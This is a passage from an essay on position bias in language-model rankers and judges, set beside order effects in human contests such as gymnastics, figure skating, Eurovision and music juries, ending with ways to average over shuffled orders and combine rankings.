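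Training also affects which slots a model favours. A reranker is a model that takes the passages a search engine has found and puts the most relevant first. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the one relevant passage through all 20 slots of a list and found that three rerankers did worse when that passage came late. A search engine had already sorted the lists used for training, so relevant passages were usually near the top. A model trained on such lists can reduce its errors by favouring early slots.

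Qiao and colleagues then trained a reranker on lists in which each passage appeared in many slots, and gave more weight to rare moves, such as from a late slot to a high rank. The new model performed almost equally well wherever the relevant passage was. In the first three slots, however, it did worse than the other three rerankers, so some of their success there probably came from the slot rather than the passage. Sorted training lists can't fully explain the position bias, because one of them, RankZephyr, had also trained on shuffled lists and still did worse with late passages.

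Favouring early passages can be reasonable in a search engine, because an early position is evidence of relevance. Shuffling the lists lowered RankZephyr's average ranking quality only from 51.1 to 49.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. In an alphabetical list of job applicants, by contrast, position carries no information about quality.

### Position or label

Du and Liu separated a preference for a slot from a preference for the slot's label, such as "A". Each of their lists contained 15 résumés, one from a person a recruiter had approved for the job and 14 chosen at random. They moved the approved résumé from slot to slot and kept the others in the same order.

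The performance measure was mean reciprocal rank. A list scores 1 if the model ranks the approved résumé first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all lists.

ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, did well when the approved résumé came first, did much worse when it came later, and improved slightly when it came at the very end. Its overall score was 0.228, compared with 0.221 for ranking 15 résumés at random. The model could hardly distinguish the approved résumé from the rest, so position determined most of its ranking. GLM-4-Plus, a commercial model with more than 100 billion parameters, scored 0.778, but it also did better when the approved résumé was near either end of the list.

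Du and Liu also fine-tuned the small model on résumés. The tuned model seemed to favour the first slot strongly, but that advantage came mostly from the letter "A". When they shuffled the labels, so that the first résumé could be "K" or "C" as easily as "A", the first slot became a disadvantage. Performance still differed by 0.21 between the best slot and the worst.

The preference for a label is hard to isolate because giving "D" to the first résumé also takes it away from the fourth. Du and Liu avoided this by giving the approved résumé a capital letter and all the others lower-case letters, so they could replace "A" with "D" without changing the rest of the list.

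The fine-tuned model did best with "A" in the first slot, "D" in the fourth and "G" in the seventh. It did better when a letter stood in its alphabetical place, and no single letter worked best in every slot. Its fine-tuning lists had only four résumés, so the link between "G" and the seventh slot probably comes from the alphabetical lists in its original training text. Researchers therefore can't simply measure label and position effects separately and add them together.

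They did not repeat the label test on GLM-4-Plus, so labels may explain part of its preference for both ends.

### Jokes, films and peer reviews

The humour rankings in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* are among the most lopsided results. Each list contained five texts in random order, so the first would finish last 20% of the time if order had no effect. The table shows how often it did. In some tests, the texts differed only in the quality that the model was ranking. In others, the writing model also had to aim for a second quality, at a fixed or random level.

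| Ranked by | Second quality | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | None | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Humour | Persuasiveness, fixed | 38.9% | 72.5% |
| Humour | Persuasiveness, random | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Persuasiveness | None | 16.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasiveness | Humour, fixed | 20.5% | 48.3% |
| Persuasiveness | Humour, random | 16.0% | 10.7% |

Most rows are based on 75 lists, so chance alone could produce figures between about 11% and 29%. Qwen fell well outside that range in both directions, putting the first text last in nearly three-quarters of one set of humour rankings and in only 4% of another.

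The high figures may come from copying rather than from the model judging the first text unfunny. The model's written answer began with last place, so if the model started by copying the first text from the prompt, it would have ranked that text last. Asking for the funniest text first would test this, because copying would then put the first text in first place. Copying alone can't explain the 4%, though.

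A habit of starting with the first item also can't explain the film rankings in the study by Bito and colleagues, who read each ranking from the probabilities the model gave to the candidates' markers. Such a habit would have helped early films, but Llama-3.2-3B favoured later ones. Two other small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, were also sensitive to order. Across the three models and two datasets, the average Kendall's tau between two shuffles of the same list ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, so 15–21% of pairs flipped.

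A model may also need to combine several opinions about one candidate. At a scientific conference, a senior reviewer reads the reviews of a paper and recommends whether to accept it. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, predicted the final decisions on 50 papers from the reviewers' scores, giving each reviewer a separate weight. The first review had a weight of 0.255 when GPT-4o decided and 0.193 when human committees did.

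Chen and colleagues don't report shuffling the reviews, so the first review may have been more informative than the others. That review being more informative would not easily explain why GPT-4o gave it about a third more weight than the committees did. But 50 papers are too few to estimate several weights precisely, particularly when reviewers of the same paper tend to agree. The result is a reason to rerun the test with the reviews shuffled, but it doesn't measure how much more models depend on the first opinion than people do.

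### Larger models and longer reasoning

Most of these rankings come from small or older models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion), as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models answered questions instead of ranking candidates, but they still had to pick one item from a list.

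The main test used about 14,000 exam questions in English, each with four options labelled (A) to (D). Li and colleagues put the correct answer in the first slot for every question, then in the second, and so on, giving four accuracy figures for each model. They did the same with a smaller set of questions in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. In another test, they supplied 20 documents with each question and put the one containing the answer in slot 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20.

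The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst slot, in percentage points. The figures for other languages are averages over the four, and those for documents are averages over English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Other languages, step by step | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
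| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

The smallest model usually has the largest gap, but the gap shrinks with model size less consistently than Li and colleagues suggest. When the models answered directly, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger one than DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap more consistently, doing so for six of the eight models.

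A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic.

The prompt can also create a position effect. When Li and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt and asked for a direct answer, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points as the correct answer moved from (A) to (B). They suggest that examples can cause this if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the labels.

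A small gap between the best and worst slots may not indicate bias, because the gap can never be negative and even an unbiased model will show one by chance. In the document test, which had 500 questions per language, a gap of two percentage points is only ten questions.

On the exam questions, accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first. The first answer was always labeled (A), so this could again be a preference for the letter. With 20 documents, most models did better when the right one was near the beginning or the end.

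Li and colleagues also ran the two DeepSeek models in thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across slots, while DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve. They looked at 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In about two-thirds of these, the version without thinking failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to pick out the most relevant one. Longer reasoning apparently helped because the model compared the documents more carefully.

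The conclusion that thinking models are "nearly immune" to position bias is based on tests of two models from one company, on questions that have a right answer.

### Close calls between good candidates

Order effects are easier to avoid when a question has a right answer, because a model that works out the answer can find it wherever it appears in the list. A choice between two strong job applicants may have no clear right answer.

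As with the verdicts on research proposals, a fixed shift in log-odds changes the probability of winning most when the chances are close to even. Suppose a model chooses between two candidates, and coming first adds 0.5 to a candidate's log-odds of winning. A candidate who is far ahead, with log-odds of 4, wins 98.9% of the time from the first slot and 97.1% from the second. If the two are equally good, whoever comes first wins 62% of the time and the other wins 38%. A model can therefore answer exam questions almost perfectly and still show a large order effect among similar applicants.

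The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when candidates are close in quality. A good average score may not reveal changes near a cutoff. Frohmann and colleagues compared five trained models with almost identical ranking quality. After a shuffle, the sets of documents each model placed above its cutoff overlapped by only 66–84%.

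*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) comes closest to testing how large, recent models rank nearly equal candidates. The researchers started with 14 job descriptions and, for each, a fictional résumé that met its requirements. They made versions of each résumé by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. For example, they removed the phrase about writing database queries from a software engineer's résumé. The versions were otherwise almost identical, but the researchers knew which was strongest, and 15 experts from the relevant fields mostly agreed with the intended order.

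Four open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, judged lists of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was the most likely to win overall. Its chance of winning was highest when it was listed last and fell as it moved towards the top, a late-position advantage.

DeepSeek-V4 was tested on both the exam questions and the résumés. On the exam questions, its accuracy varied by only 1.5 points between slots when it reasoned step by step. With the résumés, order mattered enough that, when given only two, it chose the stronger one less than half the time if that one came first. A developer who had seen only the exam results would have had little warning of this. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the closeness of the candidates may not be the only reason for the difference.

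Reasoning may also help less when there is no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on choices that depend on preferences, such as willingness to take risks. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first increased the estimated position bias in all four. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and the bias in Qwen3-8B also reversed direction. These models were prompted to reason, not trained to think at length. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models that were trained to do so, and found that longer thinking did not reliably reduce a range of other cognitive biases.

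Tests with two candidates are more encouraging. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no average position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro but a clear one in the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in any of the 2026 LLM judges it tested. The résumé experiment shows that such results don't extend to every recent model or task, but it doesn't show whether they extend to the strongest closed models. Finding out would require a similar test of those models with longer lists and several good candidates.

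### Which human contest do these rankings resemble?

The results match several human contests, depending on the model and the task.

| Slots that do better | Language models | Human contests with a similar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Llama-3.2-3B ranking films; four large models choosing résumés | Eurovision in most years, apart from the opening song |
| First or early | ChatGLM3-6B ranking résumés; search rerankers; most models on exam questions | *The Great British Bake Off* |
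| Both ends | GLM-4-Plus ranking résumés; most models searching 20 documents | The Japanese comedy show |

The direction of the bias can change with the model and the task. On the same résumés, ChatGLM3-6B strongly favoured the first slot, while GLM-4-Plus favoured both ends of the list. DeepSeek-V4 favoured late résumés, but on exam questions models generally did best when the correct answer came first. The order of the possible scores in a marking guide can also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that some models lean towards the first score and others towards the last.

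It is less clear whether list length changes the direction of the order effect. Short and long lists have given different results, but mostly in experiments that also used different models and tasks. When Bito and colleagues changed only the length, from 15 to 50 films, films in later slots still had an advantage.

Late-position advantage and the Bake Off's first-dish advantage are therefore both poor general predictions for listwise ranking. Order effects can differ even when the formats are similar. The Bake Off judges rank from worst to best, as Qwen did in the humour rankings, but the first dish tends to do well with the judges, while the first text often came last with Qwen.

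Similar curves are also weak evidence of similar causes. People who hear a list of words tend to remember the first and last ones best, which produces a curve much like GLM-4-Plus's. But the model doesn't have to remember the middle résumés, because their full text is still in its prompt. If Wang and colleagues are right, its curve could come from two parts of the architecture that favour opposite ends of the list. Similarly, a preference for the letter "A" wouldn't explain why a baker does well when their dish is first on the table.

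Researchers can tell the causes apart by changing something that should matter for only one of them. Shuffling the labels tests for a preference for certain letters, and asking for the worst candidate first tests for copying. Retraining on evenly mixed lists shows how much of the effect comes from sorted training data. These changes have little to do with tiredness or a full stomach, so an effect that responds to them probably has a different cause from the order effect in a human jury.

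In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), language models chose from a single column of 48 songs. Most picked songs almost evenly from the whole list, although Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early ones. Position seems to have influenced people much more in an earlier experiment with the same kind of list, probably because few of them looked through all 48 titles. A model processes every title in its prompt, so it can't favour the early songs by stopping before the end. The comparison between people and models is indirect, because the human experiment used a different layout when the songs were in random order.

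## What contest organisers do about order

When organisers draw lots for the running order, the draw is fair in that every contestant has the same chance of a good slot. But it doesn't stop judges from favouring some slots over others, so the contest can still be unfair to contestants who draw bad ones.

Suppose judges give 0.02 points more for each later slot, roughly the size of the effect in women's gymnastics finals. The last of eight gymnasts then gets 0.14 points more than the first would for the same routine. A random draw gives every gymnast the same expected bonus of 0.07 points, but the 0.14-point gap between the first and last slots still counts towards the medals. A gymnast's good and bad draws may even out over many finals, but someone who reaches the Olympics only once may have no chance to make up for a bad draw there.

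### Drawing lots

Under the 2015 rules of the International Gymnastics Federation, which Joustra and colleagues quote, officials draw lots for the order in each apparatus final. A gymnast who reaches two finals can go early in one and late in the other. Team and all-around competitions do not use a random order.

The draw stops coaches from choosing slots and keeps starting position from depending on ability. Joustra and colleagues found that the best gymnasts did not go last in the 2009 World Championship finals, although Rotthoff believed they did. Kendall's tau between qualifying rank and starting position ranged from −0.15 to 0.36 across the apparatus, and it would have been −1 if the gymnasts had competed in reverse order of qualifying rank. Judges can still favour late slots or compare each gymnast with the previous one.

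An unlucky draw can do more harm in classical music competitions, because they typically draw the order once and keep it for every round. *Queen Elisabeth Competition*, an analysis of how that contest selects its winners, describes three rounds that each narrow the field. If a competition added up the marks from three rounds, a slot that lowered a pianist's mark by half a point in each round would lower the total by one and a half points. If it drew a new order for each round, good and bad slots would partly cancel out, and luck would typically affect the total about 1.7 times as much as it affects one round, instead of three times.

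If scores rise or fall steadily with position, reversing the order in the second of two rounds would cancel the effect exactly, since whoever went first would then go last. Reversal would work badly against a penalty for going first, because the first and last contestants in the original order would each be penalised once and the rest not at all.

*Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making* (Bindas, Kontek and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of position effects at the 1960 International Chopin Piano Competition and recommends that different contestants open and close each round. The National Chopin Competition in Miami tried this in 2025 by changing the starting letter of the alphabetical order. The trial suggested that organisers should choose letters that better fit the contestants' names.

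A random starting letter makes some contestants more likely to go first than others. Suppose three pianists called Adams, Brown and Smith play in alphabetical order, starting from a randomly chosen letter. Smith opens if the letter is anything from C to S, which covers 17 of the 26 letters, while Brown opens only if it is B. Drawing a new letter for the next round also leaves most pianists with the same neighbours, so a pianist who follows the favourite in one round will usually follow the favourite in the next.

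### Figure skating

In figure skating, the scores from two rounds count towards the final result. Under the 2022 rulebook of the International Skating Union (ISU), skaters at ordinary international competitions draw their first-round starting positions at random. At championships since the 2022–23 season, officials have listed the skaters by world standing, divided them into groups and split each group in half. Skaters draw only against others in the same half, so in a group of six, each has three possible slots.

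This leaves less to luck, but skaters no longer have an equal chance of every slot. The Grand Prix, a series of invitational events, has no general draw for the first round. Skaters perform in reverse order of world standing, so any late-position advantage goes to those with the best records. Order effects are also harder to study at recent championships, because the first-round order is random only within each half-group, whereas Bruine de Bruin could treat the whole order as random.

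Skating championships used to divide skaters into groups for the second round by first-round result, send the weakest group out first, and draw lots within each group. IFS Magazine's *2020-21 season Olympic qualification* reports that the pandemic led the ISU to switch to strict reverse order, with the first-round leader skating last, so that skaters would not have to gather. The change was meant to last one season, but the ISU was still using its infectious disease guideline to set the order this way in January 2023 (ISU, 2023), and it published the change as an ordinary rule in *Communication No. 2655* in July 2024.

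The reason for keeping it is less clear. One member of the fan forum Golden Skate wrote in moonvine's thread *Long program start order* that the official reason was to make the contest easier for television networks and casual viewers, but gave no source.

Ordering the second round by results can pass on a lucky first draw. Suppose each later slot is worth b points in both rounds, and a skater draws a slot k places later than a rival of equal ability. The skater gains bk points in the first round. If there are d competitors for every point of score in that part of the field, the gain lifts the skater past bkd of them, which means skating bkd slots later in the second round. The total gain is then:

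gain over both rounds = bk + b × bkd = bk × (1 + bd)

With b at 0.1, drawing a start ten slots later adds one point to a skater's first-round score. If there are two competitors per point, the skater passes two of them and gains another 0.2 points in the second round. With five competitors per point, the second gain is 0.5. Luck in the draw therefore carries over more when scores are closer together. It can also decide who reaches the second round, since only the top 24 in singles events advance at championships.

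Under strict reverse order, each place gained moves a competitor one slot later. The old draw within groups passed on luck less evenly. At championships, the top three in the men's and women's events drew for the last three slots, and the next three drew for the three slots before those. Rising from fourth to third therefore brought a slot three places later on average, while rising from third to second brought no benefit.

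Under strict reverse order, judges also know exactly where each skater stood after the first round. If judges expect later performers to be better, as the researchers who ran the 1978 gymnastics videotape experiment suggested, the rule gives them good reason to. A member of the Golden Skate forum similarly argues that the order discourages ice dance judges from changing the ranking, though nobody there offers data.

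Changing the judges between rounds could help keep first-round marks from influencing second-round ones. Under the 2022 rulebook, World and European skating championships start with a pool of 13 judges for each event. Nine mark the first round, and the other four join five of them for the second. The four new judges have no earlier marks of their own to stay consistent with, although they still know the standings. Music competitions usually keep the same jury throughout, and Bindas and colleagues doubt that large music juries could rotate.

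### Eurovision

Eurovision has moved away from a random order. Before 2013, organisers drew the starting places by lot, according to Eurovision Universe's *Producers get more choice in running order*. From 2013, a finalist drew only the first or second half of the show, and the producers chose the exact slot. In 2024 the draw gained a third option, "producer's choice", which lets the producers put a song anywhere.

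For the 2026 final, the draw had six places for the first half, six for the second, and twelve for producer's choice (ESCplus, 2026). Only the host country, Austria, drew an exact slot, and it performed last, in the 25th slot. The Austrian broadcaster ORF set the rest of the order under the supervision of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which runs the contest, according to That Eurovision Site's *Eurovision 2026 running order* (2026).

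Drawing a half still limits where the producers can place a song. In 2026, the first half ran from slot 1 to slot 13 and the second from 14 to 25. Excluding Austria's slot, songs in the second half performed 12 places later on average than songs in the first. But the producers could move a song by up to 12 places within the first half, so their decision could affect its position as much as the draw did. The draw didn't limit where they could place the twelve songs with producer's choice.

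Robertson recalls that Jon Ola Sand, then the contest's executive supervisor, said the running order had no statistically significant effect on the result. Haan and colleagues and Bruine de Bruin had published evidence to the contrary years before producers began setting the order.

Producers choose the order for artistic and technical reasons, according to EuroMix's *Eurovision 2026 Big Four to draw Grand Final half positions tonight* (2026). However fair they try to be, one song has to go second. Fans call this the "death slot", and Robertson reports that songs there do worst in the semi-finals. Unlike a random draw, producers can deliberately keep similar songs apart. This might reduce contrast between neighbours, since in the interviews that Radbruch and Schiprowski studied, similar candidates suffered most from each other.

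Researchers may soon be able to check how the current system affects juries. Robertson compared the same jurors' rankings in the semi-finals and the final. This became impossible after 2022, when juries stopped voting in the semi-finals, but the EBU (2025) brought semi-final juries back for 2026. Repeating the comparison would require the same jurors to vote in both rounds and the EBU to publish each juror's full ranking.

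### Rules about marking

Organisers can also keep the order and change how judges mark. Waiting until the end to give marks lets judges see the whole range first, so it should help with calibration. However, other order effects have persisted with this method. Later Eurovision songs did better whether judges marked after each song or at the end, and the study-grant interviewers still showed a predecessor effect.

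Organisers can also have judges mark each performance against a fixed standard. The ISU says its judges assess each skater on specific criteria, without comparing the skater with everyone else. Its rules attach a description to each part of the scale, such as "average" for 5 to 5.75 and "very good" for 8 to 8.75. A fixed standard should reduce both calibration and contrast, but the judges still watch the skaters one after another and may compare them anyway. Gymnastics judges also deduct from a fixed starting point, yet women's execution scores still rose later in the order.

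Splitting the work between panels limits how much of the score depends on opinion. In skating, three technical officials identify each element and its difficulty, and the published rules give it a base value. Up to nine judges then raise or lower that value for quality. In gymnastics, usually two judges determine the difficulty score and five determine the execution score. A gymnast can challenge the difficulty score but not the execution score, and Joustra and colleagues argue that this rules out an order bias in difficulty scores.

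Both sports also drop the highest and lowest marks and average the rest. This protects contestants from one careless or partisan judge, but not from a bias that all the judges share. If five judges give 8.2, 8.3, 8.4, 8.5 and 8.9, the average of the middle three is 8.4. If every judge adds 0.1 because the gymnast performs late, the same two judges' marks drop out and the average becomes 8.5. Joustra and colleagues found the late-position advantage in women's gymnastics in scores that had already been trimmed this way.

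### Why a larger jury doesn't remove a shared bias

A juror's mark can be broken down like this:

mark = quality + shared order effect + that juror's own error

Averaging over more jurors shrinks the last term, because some jurors err upwards and others downwards. If n jurors make independent errors, the typical error of their average is one juror's typical error divided by √n. The shared order effect is the same in every mark, so averaging does not reduce it, however large the jury is.

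A larger jury can make a shared order effect more decisive. Suppose two pianists are equally good, every juror gives the later one an extra 0.1 points, and the random errors in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With five jurors, the later pianist gets the higher average about 65% of the time. This rises to 79% with 20 jurors and 96% with 100, because averaging more scores reduces the random error but not the 0.1-point advantage.

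Several voting rules in classical music are designed to protect the result from jurors whose marks are unusual. Bindas and colleagues describe a corrected mean, and the Queen Elisabeth and Chopin competitions have used variants of it. If a juror's mark is too far from the average, the rule moves it to a set limit. Kontek and Sosnowska developed another rule after reports that jurors at the Wieniawski violin competition had formed coalitions. It excludes the 20% of jurors whose marks are furthest from the average.

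Rules like these can penalise a juror who resists a shared bias. Suppose nine of ten jurors give the opening pianist a 7 because of the early slot, while the tenth ignores the slot and gives a 9. The average is 7.2. If scores can count for at most one point above or below the average, the organisers lower the 9 to 8.2 when they calculate the corrected mean, which reduces the only score that the order had not affected.

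### The Warsaw experiments

Bindas and colleagues tested six voting rules by having students from the Warsaw School of Economics rank the same eight landscape pictures twice. The students saw each picture for 30 seconds and, after the last one, scored them all from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), without ties. For the second vote, the researchers relabelled the pictures and reversed the order within the first four and within the last four, so the first picture moved to fourth place and the last to fifth.

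The table shows Kendall's tau between the group's two rankings under each rule.

| Rule | How it treats the scores | 2022: 19 students, 40-minute break | 2024: 19 students, 40-minute break | 2025: 11 students, five-week break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Adds up all the scores | 0.36 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Olympic mean | Drops each picture's highest and lowest score | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 20% trimmed mean | Drops the top and bottom 20% of each picture's scores | 0.40 | 0.89 | −0.04 |
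| Corrected mean | Limits scores to within one point of the average | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Kontek–Sosnowska | Drops the 20% of voters furthest from the average | 0.33 | 0.71 | −0.15 |
| Kontek–Kenner | Drops voters whose scores correlate weakly with the group's | 0.40 | 0.86 | −0.04 |

Bindas and colleagues conclude that order affected the first and third experiments but not the second. They tested whether the two rankings were correlated and treated the lack of a significant correlation as a sign of an order effect. But a group's rankings can also change because its members have no firm shared opinion. The experiments had no control group that saw the pictures in the same order both times to show how much the rankings change without reordering.

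Judging by the published scores, weak agreement among the students seems to explain much of the difference. If 19 students scored the pictures at random, a picture's average would typically be about 0.53 points from the midpoint of 4.5. In the first experiment, the typical distance was 0.59 points in the first vote and 0.50 in the second, so the students barely agreed on which pictures were better, and a few changed scores could easily have reshuffled the ranking. In the second experiment, the distances were 1.00 and 0.92, and the ranking hardly changed.

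The second experiment's results may also have been stable because students remembered their earlier scores. Four of the 19 students gave exactly the same scores both times, which could have hidden an order effect. The five-week break in the third experiment made remembering harder, but that group had only 11 students.

The results show no consistent benefit from a later slot. The four pictures that moved to later slots lost an average of 0.11 points in the first experiment, but gained 0.07 in the second and 0.34 in the third. Even in the third, the two that moved furthest lost an average of 0.36 points. The design was also poorly suited to detecting a general advantage for later slots, because no picture moved from the first half of the order to the second.

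Bindas and colleagues point to the high scores of the picture that appeared last in the first vote. But in the second and third experiments, the same picture also came top of the second vote under every rule, when it appeared fifth, so the students probably just liked it. Bindas and colleagues accept that a different starting order could have led to a different conclusion.

The experiments don't show that any voting rule protects against order effects. Within each experiment, most rules gave similar results. The Kontek–Kenner rule produced the same average scores as the Borda count in five of the six votes, so it seems to have excluded nobody in those five. Bindas and colleagues call a rule vulnerable if order can significantly change its ranking for at least one set of preferences. By that definition, almost any rule that responds to votes is vulnerable, because order can change the votes.

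All the students in each vote saw the pictures in the same order, as jurors at a live contest do. If each juror judged the entries in a different order, the position effects would partly cancel in the average. This is possible with recordings, as in the handball experiment, but not when a pianist plays once for the whole jury.

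## Shuffling the list and averaging over orders

Unlike a concert jury, an LLM judge can evaluate the same candidates in several orders. A developer can then combine the verdicts so that no result depends on one lucky or unlucky slot. Each extra order requires another call to the model. How well this works depends on which orders the developer uses, how many, and how they combine the results.

Shuffling the list once is like drawing lots for the order of a contest: every candidate has the same chance of a good position, but the order can still affect the result. *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (2026), which describes a system for translating puns, reports that the order of the candidate translations still influenced the judges' choices after the developers had randomised it.

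### A worked example

An LLM judge scores four essays. Without order effects, A would get 7.0, B 6.85, C 6.5 and D 6.0. But this judge favours essays that come later in the list, adding nothing to the score in the first slot, 0.1 points in the second, 0.2 in the third and 0.3 in the fourth.

A should win. It always beats C and D because its lead over each is larger than 0.3, the biggest possible difference in bonuses. Its lead over B is only 0.15, so B wins whenever it comes at least two slots after A. That happens in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so a single shuffle produces the wrong winner one time in four.

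Rotating the list fixes this. Each rotation moves the first essay to the end and keeps the others in the same order, so four rotations put every essay in every slot once. The table starts from A, C, B, D, one of the six orders in which B wins.

| Order | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 7.00 | 7.05 | 6.60 | 6.30 | B |
| C, B, D, A | 7.30 | 6.95 | 6.50 | 6.20 | A |
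| B, D, A, C | 7.20 | 6.85 | 6.80 | 6.10 | A |
| D, A, C, B | 7.10 | 7.15 | 6.70 | 6.00 | B |
| Average | 7.15 | 7.00 | 6.65 | 6.15 | A |

Each essay gets all four bonuses, which raises every average by 0.15 and preserves the true order. This works for any pattern of bonuses, including a large one for the first slot, as long as every essay would get the same bonus in the same slot. The ranking is also preserved if the judge compresses early marks towards the middle of the scale, because every essay appears in the early slots equally often.

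Four orders drawn at random are less reliable, because B may still get better slots than A by luck. Averaging over them puts B first about 4% of the time and produces a tie another 3% of the time.

If the judge had returned only rankings, A and B would have tied, with two first places and two second places each. The average scores put A ahead because A wins by 0.35 points when it ranks first, while B wins by only 0.05.

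### Which orders to use

Rotating the list puts each candidate in every position equally often, but a candidate that isn't first always comes right after the same candidate. In the table, C comes right after A in three of the four orders and goes first in the other. Any predecessor effect from A therefore always applies to C.

Suppose the rotations start from A, B, C, D, and an essay loses half a point when it comes right after A, the strongest. B follows A in three of the four orders, so its average falls by 0.375, from 7.0 to 6.625. C never follows A, so its average stays at 6.65. Averaging therefore ranks C above B, even though each essay appeared in every position.

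A Williams square avoids this. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, devised it for experiments in which one treatment might still be having an effect when the next begins. For four essays, one such square consists of these orders:

> A B D C
>
> B C A D
>
> C D B A
>
> D A C B

Every essay still appears in each slot once, but it also comes right after each of the other three exactly once. Statisticians call this design balanced for first-order carryover, a term that Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains. In the example, B, C and D now lose 0.125 points each and stay in the right order. A loses nothing under any choice of orders, because it can't follow itself.

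The table compares the number of calls that each design needs.

| Orders | Calls for K candidates | K = 4 | K = 7 | K = 30 | Evens out slots | Evens out predecessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible | K! | 24 | 5,040 | About 2.7 × 10³² | Yes | Yes |
| Rotations | K | 4 | 7 | 30 | Yes | No |
| Williams square | K if even, 2K if odd | 4 | 14 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Any number | – | – | – | On average | On average |

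Only the first design makes the result completely independent of the original order, and it is practical only for very short lists. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) used it on exam questions with four possible answers. Averaging over all 24 orders raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 62.1% to 72.0% on one set of questions. FlanT5-3B, which was much less sensitive to order, improved only from 85.7% to 86.1% on the same set.

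*Hearing the Order* (2025) studied models that answer questions about audio recordings. Rotating the answer options improved performance, and using every possible order improved it further. The extra gain may have come from varying which options were next to each other, or from taking a vote over more runs.

A Williams square balances only which candidate comes immediately before each one. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts also depended on those it gave two and three proposals earlier. Williams gives a larger design that balances these earlier positions too, but it needs K(K − 1) orders for K candidates, or 42 for seven, and exists only when K is a prime or a power of a prime. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used an ordinary Williams square to order the ten therapy approaches it offered to each of 16 language models. It ran each of the ten orders three times, for 30 runs per patient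 case per model.

Some lists are too long to fit in one prompt. *JointRank* (2025) handles them by splitting the candidates into overlapping blocks, having the model rank each block, and combining the results. With seven candidates, the blocks could be ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC. Every pair then appears together in exactly one block, and every candidate appears once in each of the three slots. But each pair appears in only one order, so it would make sense to have the model rank each block again with its order reversed.

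### How to combine rankings

Scores can be averaged, but lists of letters ranked from best to worst need another rule. With K candidates, the Borda count gives K − 1 points for first place, K − 2 for second, and so on down to zero, then adds up each candidate's points from all the rankings. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the collected rankings, where a disagreement is a pair of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders.

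The two rules can choose different winners. Suppose a model ranks three candidates in five shuffles, giving A > B > C three times and B > C > A twice. The Borda count gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2, so B wins. Under Kemeny's rule A wins, because three of the five rankings put A above both B and C. The ranking A > B > C has four pairwise disagreements with the five collected rankings, while B > A > C has five.

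*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) lists two weaknesses of the Borda count that this example also shows. The count treats every step in the ranking as equally large, so A's two last places lower its score a lot. The winner can also change when an irrelevant candidate leaves. If C drops out, A beats B three points to two.

Nobody knows a fast way to find the best ranking under Kemeny's rule for every long list. With up to about ten candidates, a computer can try every ranking. For longer lists, Bito and colleagues start with the candidates sorted by how often they beat the others, then swap pairs until no swap reduces the number of disagreements. The result may not be the best ranking, but it is usually close.

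Researchers began using both rules for LLM ranking in 2023. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shuffled a list of recommendations several times, merged the rankings by each item's position, and called this bootstrapping. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined the rankings from 20 shuffles by Kemeny's rule and called the method permutation self-consistency.

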